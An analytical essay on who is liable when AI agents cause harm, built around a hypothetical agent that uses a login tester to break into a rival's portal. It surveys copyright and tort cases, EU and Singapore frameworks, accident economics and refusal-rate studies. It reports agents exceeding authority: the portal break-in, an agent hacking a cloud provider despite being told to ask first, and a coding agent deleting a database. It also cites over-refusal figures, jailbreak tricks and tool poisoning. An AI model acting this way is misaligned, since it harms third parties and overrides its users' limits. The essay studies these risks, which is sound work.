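### Copyright cases from *Sony* to *Cox*

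Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, so American courts have had to decide in copyright cases when a supplier is liable for its customers' wrongs. Lawyers call this secondary liability. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court held that selling the machine to the public was lawful because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later.

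In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court allowed a claim against two companies that distributed file-sharing software, although the software also had lawful uses, because a supplier that deliberately encourages infringement can be liable for it. The companies had advertised to users of an earlier infringing service, declined to filter out infringing files and depended on heavy use of the software for revenue.

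A jury awarded the music companies in *Cox* one billion dollars because Cox kept serving customers it knew had infringed, though an appeals court later ordered a new trial on the amount. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for that purpose. To show that intent, a claimant must prove that the provider either induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough, and neither is failing to stop them.

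Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule too narrow. She wrote that it would let a provider safely sell a connection to someone who tells it that another company cut him off for piracy. Congress had offered internet providers a safe harbour if they adopted a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and she thought providers now had no reason to seek it. The majority answered that the safe harbour only adds a defence and does not create liability. Academics also disagree about how far the decision should reach. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the majority as apparently dropping the usual test of knowledge plus a material contribution, while Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, welcome the decision as a "corrective".

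A court could borrow these tests for the rival's claim, even though it is not about copyright. The volunteer passes all of them, because administrators use the login tester lawfully and the volunteer never suggested breaking into anything. A download page promising access to "any customer portal" would be inducement. A version that worked only with leaked passwords and hid its attempts from the website's owner might count as tailored to break-ins.

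The developer passes even more easily, since its model has many lawful uses and its usage policy forbids break-ins. This is a reason to doubt the test, because *Sony* gives more protection to more general products, even if their generality is what makes them dangerous. A developer could still fail the inducement test by advertising a model that "never says no", particularly to people whom other developers had banned.

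The internet provider in *Cox* also could not directly control what its customers did online. A developer, having trained its model, has a good deal of control over what it will do for a customer. The majority's reasoning therefore supports the developer less well than it supports the volunteer, who lost control of the tester on releasing it.

### Knowing and substantial assistance

Outside copyright, the rival could accuse a supplier of aiding and abetting, which American courts define by how knowingly and how substantially one party assisted another's wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their platforms, and their algorithms recommended some of the group's material. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not amount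 to aiding and abetting, because the companies had given the group no special treatment and their connection with the attack was remote. An aider must take part in the wrong consciously and culpably, with the aim of helping it succeed. Courts may require less proof of knowledge when the aider gave a lot of direct help.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied the same idea to a physical product. Mexico said American gun makers had aided dealers who illegally sold guns that ended up with drug cartels. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the makers knew it, but Mexico had not shown that the makers assisted any particular illegal sale or wanted such sales to succeed. The Court treated the makers' failure to impose stricter rules on dealers as mere inaction.

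The volunteer is in a stronger position than the gun makers. Some users will misuse the tester, but the volunteer does not know which ones and makes no money from them. If a user asked how to get past another company's lockout, however, answering would be specific help. Export law defines knowledge more broadly, so a supplier would be held responsible more readily under it than under these cases.

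Before the break-in, the developer knew at most that its model sometimes did such things. Suppose the rival then warned the developer, identified the retailer's account and sent the logs, and the agent broke into another company's portal a week later. Justice Sotomayor explains in her *Cox* opinion that courts can infer intent when someone acts knowing that harm is substantially certain, as when someone hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody. The developer's knowledge would be more specific than Cox's, since the account belongs to one business and the logs show what its agent did. But a second break-in may not have been substantially certain.

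Both aiding and inducement also assume that somebody else committed the main wrong. In the login case, the employee did not intend a break-in and the model is not a person. If the retailer was only careless, and did not realise it, there was no wrongdoing that the volunteer and the developer could have knowingly assisted. The rival would then have a negligence claim against the retailer but no claim against the suppliers. This gap in liability is smaller than the one that worried the Munich court, because the rival can still sue somebody, but it would be just as large if the retailer were bankrupt.

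Under these decisions, the rival can still argue that the developer was itself careless in designing the model. A supporter of the knowledge rule would have to explain why such claims should also require proof of knowledge. One answer is that otherwise any claimant could recast "you helped them" as "you should have designed it so that they couldn't", and the limits in *Taamneh* would have little effect. That worry is fair for the volunteer, whose program only carried out the commands it was given, but less convincing for the developer, whose own product chose to break in.

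### Composing, acting and following instructions

Unlike a platform, which carries what other people wrote, a model composes its own text and, in an agent, decides what to do next. Schneier argues that AI summaries do more than carry other people's words because the AI rewrites its sources and exercises editorial discretion. A company that hired people to write the summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and Schneier sees no reason to treat it more leniently for using software.

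The developer's best reply is that its model does all this at a user's direction. The Berlin court accepted a similar argument when it stressed the role of the user's question. But users direct a model to varying degrees, as another judgment from the same Munich regional court recognised. In November 2025, the court held OpenAI liable to GEMA, a German music rights society, because OpenAI's models reproduced song lyrics. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), whoever runs the model normally controls its output. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not through simple prompts. OpenAI's appeal is before a higher court in Munich.

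The employee's request for prices was a simple prompt, so by that test the employee did not take control of the break-in. A user who spent an hour tricking the model into attacking a portal probably would have. The test seems sensible for agents too, because it depends on who supplied the harmful part of the plan. It also allows for shared control, for example if the employee had written "get past the login if you have to".

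But it does not settle which company was in control. Google and OpenAI each developed the model and ran the service. In the login case, the retailer ran the agent and the developer trained the model, so some of the Munich court's reasons for holding Google responsible would apply to the retailer and others to the developer. Schneier would treat an agent as acting for whoever deploys it, which here is the retailer.

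Rules based on notice also work less well for actions than for text. A false summary may keep appearing until somebody removes it, so a complaint can prevent most of the damage. The break-in was over before the rival could complain. A rule that required the developer to act only after a warning might protect the next company whose portal the agent tried to enter, but it would not have prevented the rival's loss of 900,000 euros.

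## The view that everyone in the chain should answer to the victim

The rival can trace the break-in to the retailer, but it does not know which model the retailer used, who wrote the login tester or what their contracts say. If each party can defend itself by blaming the other two, the rival may have to sue all three, pay experts to examine the model and the program, and still lose because it blamed the wrong one. It would be simpler to let the rival collect its whole loss from any responsible party and let the parties divide the cost among themselves.

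They are in a better position to do that than the rival is. The retailer and the developer can agree by contract who will pay for a break-in and who must carry insurance. They also hold the logs and test results that show what went wrong. (The volunteer fits this argument less well, because an author who gives software away has usually agreed nothing with its users beyond a licence that disclaims liability.)

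This view specifies how much a responsible party owes the victim, but it still needs a rule for deciding who is responsible. Its supporters often use strict product liability as that rule.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

EU law comes closest to this view in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 law still governs older ones. A model released in the autumn of 2026 would therefore start out under the 1985 law, though a substantial update might bring it under the new one.

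The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, name AI systems and add that software counts whether customers install it or use it over a network. The recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, but that exclusion is unlikely to cover software that tries passwords on a portal.

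A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court must consider how people are likely to use the product, including some kinds of misuse, and how other products connected to it might affect it. A developer that expects customers to connect tools to its model therefore could not ask the court to judge the model on its own. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the resulting harm, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe. This test is easier for claimants than the usual American one because they need not describe a safer design, although a court may still consider whether one existed.

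### Users, manufacturers and component makers

The Directive applies to manufacturers, importers and some other businesses in the supply chain, but not to someone who merely uses a product. If the retailer bought a finished agent and gave it instructions, anyone the agent harmed would have to sue the retailer under national law. If the retailer assembled the agent itself, it is probably a manufacturer, because the definition includes a business that develops a product "for their own use". It would then have put the agent into service, as the Directive requires, by using it at work for the first time.

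A retailer that buys a finished agent and adds a password tester is harder to classify. A business that substantially modifies a product and puts it into service becomes its manufacturer. But unless product safety rules set a different test, a change is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. A company that designs an agent to accept new tools presumably foresees that customers will add some, though perhaps not a password tester. The retailer might therefore fall outside the Directive, even though it made the most dangerous choice.

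In the login case, the developer's model is a component of the retailer's agent. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's maker included it or agreed to its inclusion. The product's maker is also liable for defects in the component, so a victim does not have to find out which maker caused the defect.

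The component maker has a defence if it can prove that the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from the product maker's instructions to it. The developer would argue that the retailer designed a dangerous agent by giving it a password tester and no supervision. That is a good defence if the same model stops at locked pages when it runs in a carefully built agent. If it would guess passwords there too, the defect is in the model. The Directive does not specify what happens when both designs are partly to blame.

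Companies that sell finished agents have some protection from their customers' choices. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not agree to the inclusion of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. A company whose agent can connect to any MCP server is therefore not liable for every defective tool that customers find online. It would be liable for a defect in a tool it had presented as part of the agent. In the recitals' example, the maker of a television advertised with a video app is liable for a defect in the app, even though customers must download it from another company.

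The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, even if the code is posted in a public repository. The volunteer is therefore not liable under it. According to the recitals, a business that builds such software into its own commercial product can be liable for the software's defects in the author's place. A company that gives a tool away to attract paying customers is less protected, because the Directive covers commercial supply even when it is free. The same may be true of a company that publishes a model's weights for free.

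When two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. The business that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. Contracts within the chain cannot reduce what the victim receives, and national law cannot cap it.

Under a special rule, a manufacturer can agree never to seek recourse from a small company that supplies it with software. But the agreement binds only that manufacturer. If the retailer had made this promise to a small company that sold it the login tester, a victim could still sue the company, and perhaps the developer could too, after paying the victim.

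### The rival and a private customer

The rival cannot claim under the Directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim. The Directive also covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover lost business, and the agent copied the rival's prices without destroying them. PocketOS, the software company whose coding agent deleted its live database, would not qualify either, because it used the data for business. Both companies would have to rely on contract or on national rules about fault.

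Suppose instead that the rival prints photo books and its customers store their pictures in the portal. The agent logs in with a private customer's password and, while looking for prices, deletes her wedding photos. A specialist charges 4,000 euros to restore them. She can claim the full amount from the retailer if it built the agent and the agent was defective, or from the developer if the model was defective, but she cannot claim from the volunteer.

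Under the Directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, even when it helped cause the damage. The recitals apply this to someone who exploits a security flaw. The developer therefore cannot reduce the customer's claim by blaming the employee's vague instruction or the rival's failure to lock the account after repeated attempts. The customer's own carelessness can count against her, however. The recitals mention a victim who fails to install a security update, and the developer might make the same argument about a customer whose password was "123456".

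Small changes in the facts could leave her with nothing. If the rival had a backup and restored the photos for free, she would have no material loss, and any award for distress would depend on national law. If she also used the photos for work, she could not claim for them at all, although she could claim for a damaged camera she used both at home and at work. If the agent had only copied her address, she would have to rely on data protection law. The Directive helps her obtain evidence and prove a defect, but a claim for 4,000 euros may not be worth the cost of a lawsuit about how a model works.

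EU law has largely adopted the view that everyone in the chain should answer to the victim, for private individuals whose losses are of a kind it covers. Excluding business losses limits manufacturers' liability, but it also leaves out much of the harm that agents are likely to do, because so many of them work for one business and deal with the systems of another.

### The AI Act and tool suppliers

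Supporters of this view also rely on businesses to settle their shares by contract, and the EU's AI Act requires some of them to make a related agreement. According to the European Commission's online version of *Article 25*, which includes amendments from July 2026, the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies the system's models, tools or other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

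Suppliers who release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the volunteer would need no agreement. Suppliers of general-purpose models are not exempt, even if they release the models under such a licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says that authors of free tools "should be encouraged" to document them in widely accepted ways.

The price search is probably not high-risk, but hiring is. If the retailer bought an ordinary office agent and began using it to choose between job applicants, the retailer would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to tell the retailer about the agent's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give the retailer access for testing. The original provider can avoid these obligations by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many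 providers will surely do so.

These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that real supply chains are often "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act.

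Article 25 does not specify who should compensate a victim. A written agreement could still help a developer and a retailer divide the loss afterwards, because it would show what each had told the other about the model's weaknesses.

### The American rule on component parts

American law protects a supplier more when its own component was sound. The leading statement of the rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted it in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), a case about a factory accident.

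McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses that made parts for microwave ovens. In 1996 he reached into a press to remove a scrap of metal, and a colleague at the main controls restarted the line. Davis lost three fingers and half his thumb. Komatsu had made the press and fitted it with an infrared beam that stopped the machine when interrupted. But the layout of the line put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the beam switched off. Davis's own expert criticised the line but not the press as a separate machine.

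Megan Garcia's claim against Google relies on Section 5, which makes a supplier liable for a defective component, or for a sound one if the supplier participated substantially in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. The Tennessee court accepted both parts of the rule but left the federal courts to decide how they applied to Komatsu.

The rule exists so that a supplier does not have to check the designs of every business that buys from it. Otherwise, a company that sells furnaces, presses or lumber would need experts in all its customers' trades. This reasoning is persuasive for a login tester, which thousands of people might connect to agents its author has never seen. It also holds in part for a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot review every agent that customers build but can test how the model behaves when an agent reaches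 a locked page.

A supplier's role counts as "substantial participation" if it designs a component for one specific product, helps to alter the product so that the component fits, or has a major say in which component to use. Building to the customer's specifications does not count, nor does giving technical advice alone. If the developer's engineers had helped the retailer choose the login tester and adapt the agent to use it, the developer might be liable even if its model was sound. Publishing a guide on how to connect tools would not be enough.

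In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida drew a similar line when it allowed the claim against Google to proceed. If Character Technologies had merely used technology that Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own models and intellectual property to the app, as well as computing services the app could not have existed without. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the car maker. Even joint design was not substantial participation in that case, because most components are designed to work inside something larger.

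Under both EU and American rules, a supplier that sells a sound component and takes no part in the larger design will usually owe nothing. "Everyone in the chain" means everyone whose own contribution was defective or careless, so the developer's liability still depends on whether a model that will break in is defective. In the EU, the component-maker defence helps the developer only if it can blame the retailer's design for the agent's defect, while in America the claimant normally has to prove that the model was defective or that the developer took part in the design.

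### Singapore's discussion paper

Unlike the Directive and section 5, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), was written specifically about agents. It reports the views of a working group of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies, including staff of Google, Meta and OpenAI. The group discussed private law between March and May 2026 and did not recommend any particular policy.

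The paper separates "tooling providers", who supply the interfaces and MCP servers that agents call, from model developers, the companies that build agents, and the businesses and people who use those agents. A tooling provider controls the tool's code and security and how others can reach it, for example by limiting the rate of calls, but not when or why an agent calls it. The distinction is useful, though the volunteer, who does not host the login tester, has even less control than the paper assumes.

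In the paper's main example, Alice uses an AI agent that a company sells to the public as a personal assistant. She keeps her details in a document on a cloud provider's servers and tells the agent to ask her before doing anything with serious consequences. One night she asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The provider's servers are down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into them to get the document. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that it should ask her first, but also that she is probably asleep and the class will fill up. The hack prolongs the outage, costs the provider money and exposes other customers' documents, which leads to identity theft.

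Like the rival, the cloud provider is a business whose system somebody else's agent broke into. The group thought the provider would face several obstacles in a negligence claim. Everyone in the chain could foresee that carelessness might cause damage, but their relationship with the victim might be too distant to create a duty of care. If such a distant relationship were enough, a company that sells an agent might owe a duty to the whole world. Some of the group thought control could help to answer this concern, since those who decide how agents work should have the likely victims in mind.

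The group then looked at what each party could reasonably have done. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed where those safeguards were weak. The company selling the agent could have tested it for the same problems and given Alice ways to supervise it. Alice only had to meet the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and the group doubted that such a person should have to watch a general-purpose agent all the time. The tool, a program that clicked and typed in a browser, "did not malfunction", because it did exactly what the model selected. Its provider would be at fault only if it should have added a safeguard, such as blocking a website already known to be harmful.

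By that reasoning, the retailer looks worse than Alice, who told her agent to ask first. The volunteer looks slightly worse than the browser tool's provider, because it is easier to foresee that a login tester will be used on someone else's login page than that a browser will be used in a hack. The group also brought up the victim's own precautions. A business that knows agents use its website may one day have to guard against them, and could recover less in damages if it does not.

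Even if the cloud provider proved carelessness, a court might find the hack too remote from it, because a break-in is a surprising escalation from booking a class. Some of the group replied that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so the unexpected is foreseeable. As the paper notes, that argument would make every harm foreseeable unless somebody specifies what kind of harm to expect. AI firms' later disclosures of break-ins have weakened the objection that hacking is too remote.

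The group also considered what would happen if everyone had taken reasonable care and the agent broke in anyway. Under negligence, the victim would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the victim could claim against any member of a defined set of parties, such as the developer, the company that built the agent and the deployer. Those parties would then divide the cost according to their responsibility. Because a dispute over that division could take years, one of them might have to pay the victim first, because it could afford to or because it was closest to the harm. The paper does not include tooling providers in its example of such a set.

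The members disagreed about whether strict liability would be wise. It would spare victims a technical argument about who was at fault and give companies a reason to limit what their agents do. But companies might stay out of a market in which one agent could cause losses almost anywhere. Users might also become careless, and a developer would be liable even if it had invested in safeguards. Some members answered that even a careful developer releases its agent knowing that agents are unpredictable.

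Contribution partly addresses the worry about carelessness. If the developer pays first and the retailer must then repay most of the money, the retailer still has a reason to restrict its tools, and a careful developer ends up paying less than a careless one. This fails if the retailer is bankrupt, or if a powerful company writes contracts that push the cost onto a weaker one. The group expected unequal bargaining power to remain a problem under either kind of liability.

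Possible compromises include limiting the amount of liability, or applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or to agents sold to consumers. Restricting it to consumer agents would again leave the rival without a strict liability claim, because its loss came from an agent that one business used against another. Most of the group thought ordinary law could deal with many cases, although proving them would be slow and expensive.

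### When the retailer cannot pay

One party's insolvency costs the others more when that party has the largest share. Suppose that a small company, not the volunteer, sold the login tester, and that national law lets the rival recover its 900,000 euros. A court assigns 60% of the responsibility (540,000 euros) to the retailer, 30% (270,000 euros) to the developer and 10% (90,000 euros) to the tool company. The retailer is bankrupt and pays nothing.

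Under several liability, the rival collects 270,000 from the developer and 90,000 from the tool company, or 360,000 in all, and bears the retailer's 540,000 share itself. Under joint and several liability, the rival can collect the full 900,000 from either solvent company. If it collects from the developer, the developer can recover 90,000 from the tool company and bears the remaining 810,000. If it collects from the tool company, that company can recover 270,000 from the developer and bears the remaining 630,000.

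A third rule divides the missing share between the solvent companies in proportion to their own shares. The developer's share is three times the tool company's, so the developer pays three quarters of the missing 540,000, or 405,000, and the tool company pays the other 135,000. In total, the developer pays 675,000 and the tool company 225,000. German law has a similar rule for when one of several joint debtors cannot pay its part. The Directive leaves such matters to national law, so the result may depend on where the case is heard.

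| Rule | Rival receives | Developer bears | Tool company bears | Rival bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 360,000 | 270,000 | 90,000 | 540,000 |
| Joint and several, developer pays first | 900,000 | 810,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Joint and several, tool company pays first | 900,000 | 270,000 | 630,000 | 0 |
| Missing share divided in proportion | 900,000 | 675,000 | 225,000 | 0 |

Critics of joint and several liability complain that the richest party pays for other people's faults, and the figures support them. A developer that pays first bears three times its own share, and a tool company that pays first bears seven times its share, perhaps only because the rival found it easier to sue. But under several liability, the rival bears the retailer's 540,000 share instead. If someone has to bear that loss, it is hard to see why it should be the only party to which the court assigned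 no responsibility.

The complaint is much stronger when the rich party was not at fault. In one of the American decisions that the Tennessee court quoted, the court objected to giving plaintiffs "an additional pocket to look to for recovery", but that case concerned a company that had made a part to its customer's specifications. The component-parts rule deals with that problem by keeping such companies out of the case, but it does not help a developer whose own product was 30% responsible for the harm.

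Dividing the missing share in proportion removes the luck, because each solvent company bears two and a half times its own share whichever one the rival sues. It is still hard on the tool company, which owes 225,000 euros for a 10% contribution. It also protects the developer only while the tool company can pay. If the penniless volunteer takes the tool company's place again, the developer bears all 900,000 euros.

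Some American states try to protect minor contributors by limiting joint and several liability to defendants above a certain share of the fault, often 50%. In this example, a 50% threshold would give the rival a claim for the whole loss against the retailer, but the retailer has no money, so the rival would still collect only 360,000. A threshold of 25% would spare the tool company from joint liability and let the rival collect the rest of the loss from the developer, or the whole loss if the developer also had to cover the tool company's share.

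Unlike the rival, the developer can also protect itself by requiring business customers to carry insurance before they connect its model to tools that act on other people's systems. If the retailer's policy had covered its 540,000 euros, the rival would have recovered its whole loss under any of these rules, and neither the developer nor the tool company would have paid more than its own share.

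## Who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost

Economists who study accidents start with prevention, because dividing a loss such as the rival's 900,000 euros does nothing to prevent the next break-in. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. If one party has to bear a loss, it should be the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident for the least money. A party that expects to pay for accidents will take precautions that cost less than the losses they would prevent and skip those that cost more, as Calabresi thought it should.

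Courts rarely know enough to calculate these costs. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test so that a court need only ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it, and to act on the result. In the login case, that would be the retailer for the agent's access and the developer for the model's behaviour.

### Two precautions in the login case

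Suppose the retailer's agent, as the retailer set it up, has a 10% chance of causing the rival's loss of 900,000 euros. The expected loss is then 90,000 euros. The retailer could have an employee approve every login test, which would cost 5,000 euros and cut the chance to 4%. That would reduce the expected loss by 54,000 euros, more than ten times its cost. The volunteer could make the program check that its user owns the site being tested. This check would cost 30,000 euros, mostly in working time, and cut the chance to 7%. It would reduce the expected loss by only 27,000 euros, so it is not worth building for the retailer alone.

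But the volunteer builds the check once and every operator gets it. If ten operators face the same risk as the retailer, the check saves 270,000 euros and still costs 30,000. Ten approval steps save 540,000 and cost 50,000. If operators use both, and approval removes 60% of the risk and the check removes 30% of what remains, the chance of harm falls to 2.8%. The table adds what everyone spends on precautions to the losses they can still expect, in euros.

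| Precaution | One operator | Ten operators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| Approval step only | 41,000 | 410,000 |
| Ownership check only | 93,000 | 660,000 |
| Both | 60,200 | 332,000 |

Approval alone is the cheapest arrangement when there is one operator, but with ten it is worth having both precautions. A court that had to name a single cheapest cost avoider would name the operators in either case. If only the operators then took precautions, the total cost with ten of them would be 78,000 euros higher than with both precautions in place.

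### Paying once and paying at every use

Most people who download the login tester are much less likely than the retailer to cause such a loss. In the earlier example, each of its 20,000 users had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. Approval steps for all of them would cost 100 million euros and prevent 10.8 million in losses. The ownership check would cost 30,000 euros and prevent 5.4 million if it worked equally well for everyone. Deliberate intruders would delete it, but even if only a tenth of the losses were accidents, it would still prevent 540,000 euros' worth. Approval makes sense for the few operators who run large risks, but the check can be worthwhile even when each user's risk is tiny, because the author pays for it only once.

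This helps the case for holding developers responsible, since a popular model has far more users than a login tester. Suppose training the model to stop at locked pages would cost 300,000 euros and halve the retailer's risk. Seven operators like the retailer would be enough to justify the expense. But a model that stops more often will sometimes stop when it should have carried on. At the earlier rate of one loss like the retailer's a year per 100,000 business customers, halving the risk is worth 4.50 euros per customer a year. One mistaken stop that wastes ten minutes of an administrator's time costs more than that.

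The volunteer's problem is that they earn nothing from the check. Ten operators could pay 3,000 euros each and all come out ahead, but they do not know one another, and each would prefer that the others pay.

### Why one payer can leave the others careless

Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) examines accidents that more than one party can prevent. A party that cares only about money takes a precaution when it saves that party more than it costs. If the retailer always pays for break-ins, the volunteer gains nothing by building the check, however many operators it would protect. If the developer always pays and cannot recover anything from the retailer, the retailer can save 5,000 euros by dropping the approval step, which raises the developer's expected losses by 54,000 euros.

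Dividing liability also weakens these incentives. Suppose five operators use the tester, all with approval steps, and the volunteer owes a third of any loss. The check would cost 30,000 euros and prevent 54,000 euros of losses, so it is worth building. But it would reduce the volunteer's own expected payments by only 18,000 euros, which is less than the check costs.

Negligence law can solve this problem, at least in theory, because a party that takes every worthwhile precaution owes nothing. If the five operators have been careful and the volunteer has not, the volunteer alone faces the remaining 180,000 euros of expected losses and would rather spend 30,000 on precautions. This works only if courts can recognise which precautions were worthwhile and the volunteer has assets to lose. Negligence law also gives developers little reason to look for precautions that courts have not yet considered.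 But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that it can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

A party that expects to pay for the harm can also pay the others to take precautions. For example, the retailer might pay more for a model that reliably stops at locked pages, if it can tell which models do.

Much of Shavell's analysis concerns accidents that the victim could have helped to prevent. Here, the rival could have locked each account after a few failed logins, which is usually cheap and would have hindered human intruders as well. It may therefore have been the cheapest cost avoider. If somebody else always compensates the rival in full, it has less reason to take such precautions. Strict liability avoids this problem only if a careless victim loses some or all of its claim.

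### How often models refuse when they have tools

The developer's 300,000 euros would be well spent only if training reliably stops the model from helping with harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, reports refusal rates for four Claude models working as coding agents. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests, such as requests for malware, ten times each, and the models refused 83.6% to 90.7% of the time. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks, they refused 84.7% to 93.8% of the time. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards in its products, so a customer might see fewer failures.

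Models refuse harmful tasks less often when they have tools to carry them out. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful tasks, presented in several ways. In ordinary conversation, the models refused 72.5% to 99.8% of the tasks. When they had suitable tools and an instruction to use them, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from refusing 94.1% of the tasks to 9.6%.

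In the experiment, telling the models that they were agents had little effect on refusals if they had no tools. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the instructions were to reply in words. The retailer chose to connect the login tester, and may therefore have made its model less likely to refuse, but the developer is the one that can test for this effect and train against it.

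Access to tools reduces refusals less in some proprietary models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that accept images as well as text. On average, proprietary models failed to refuse 22.1% of harmful requests without tools and 26.3% with them, while the rate for open-weight models rose from 40.7% to 47.7%.

Operators can change how often a model makes forbidden tool calls with little effort, by rewording the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models from several developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company. Most of the requests were improper, and many used tricks to get around refusals. The experiment varied a few sentences in the system prompt. One version told the model to verify that an action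 was authorised before calling a tool, and another urged it to call tools proactively. Depending on the wording, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57 in the most affected.

A retailer could add a safety sentence to its system prompt in a minute, which is good evidence for the view that operators should answer for the harm. But the same sentence works much better on some models than on others. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that five open-weight models had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Replacing neutral wording in the system prompt with safety wording cut the figure from 37% to 11% for one model, but only from 25% to 23% for another. An operator cannot know how well such wording will work on its model without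 testing it.

Cartagena and Teixeira also used separate software to block forbidden tool calls. This reduced leaks of private information in all six models, although the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. A block that the operator controls can therefore be useful even if the model still attempts harmful calls.

Refusal rates are an imperfect measure of danger, because a model may fail at a harmful task, or give a harmless answer, without explicitly refusing. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests on its own but only 8.7% as part of a drug-research agent. Yet harmful requests succeeded only 2.7% of the time with the model alone and 1.3% with the agent.

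Mistaken refusals can be rare. Anthropic's four models completed 96.9% to 99.7% of 61 legitimate security requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Opus 5, which refused the fewest malicious coding requests, also helped most often with legitimate ones. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Mistaken refusals can be far more common in other fields. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology questions without tools. Gupta and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by altering the models' internal activity, but adjustments strong enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also blocked harmless ones or garbled the output.

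These tests do not provide the 10% figure in the login case. They mostly measure how models respond to requests that are improper from the start, whereas the retailer's employee only asked for prices.

### What tool registries check

A registry could protect everyone who downloads a tool from it by checking the tool once, but checking every tool would be a lot of work. *Ads for Agents* (2026) counts 98,542 open MCP servers offering 1,179,788 tools. At an hour per tool, about 600 people would need a year to review them all. Automated testing also has limits, since the researchers got a usable result from only 60.3% of the tools they called.

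Much of the published data on vetting concerns skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent to do a task. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) describes how three marketplaces evaluate skills. ClawHub scans them for malware, hidden instructions and excessive permissions, and uses a language model to judge five other things, including how a skill handles credentials. SkillHub scores six qualities, one of which is security. SkillsMP provides no evaluation data.

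Faults are common enough to justify some vetting. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. *@skills* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found 5.5% were vulnerable to tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model.

But the login tester would probably pass all of these checks, because it contains no malware and works as described. Such checks mainly protect the person who installs a tool, whereas the rival needed protection from a tool somebody else had installed. A registry could help by refusing to list password testers that lack an ownership check. It would need to look closely at only a few kinds of tool, and it could supply a standard check for authors to copy, so that no volunteer had to spend 30,000 euros.

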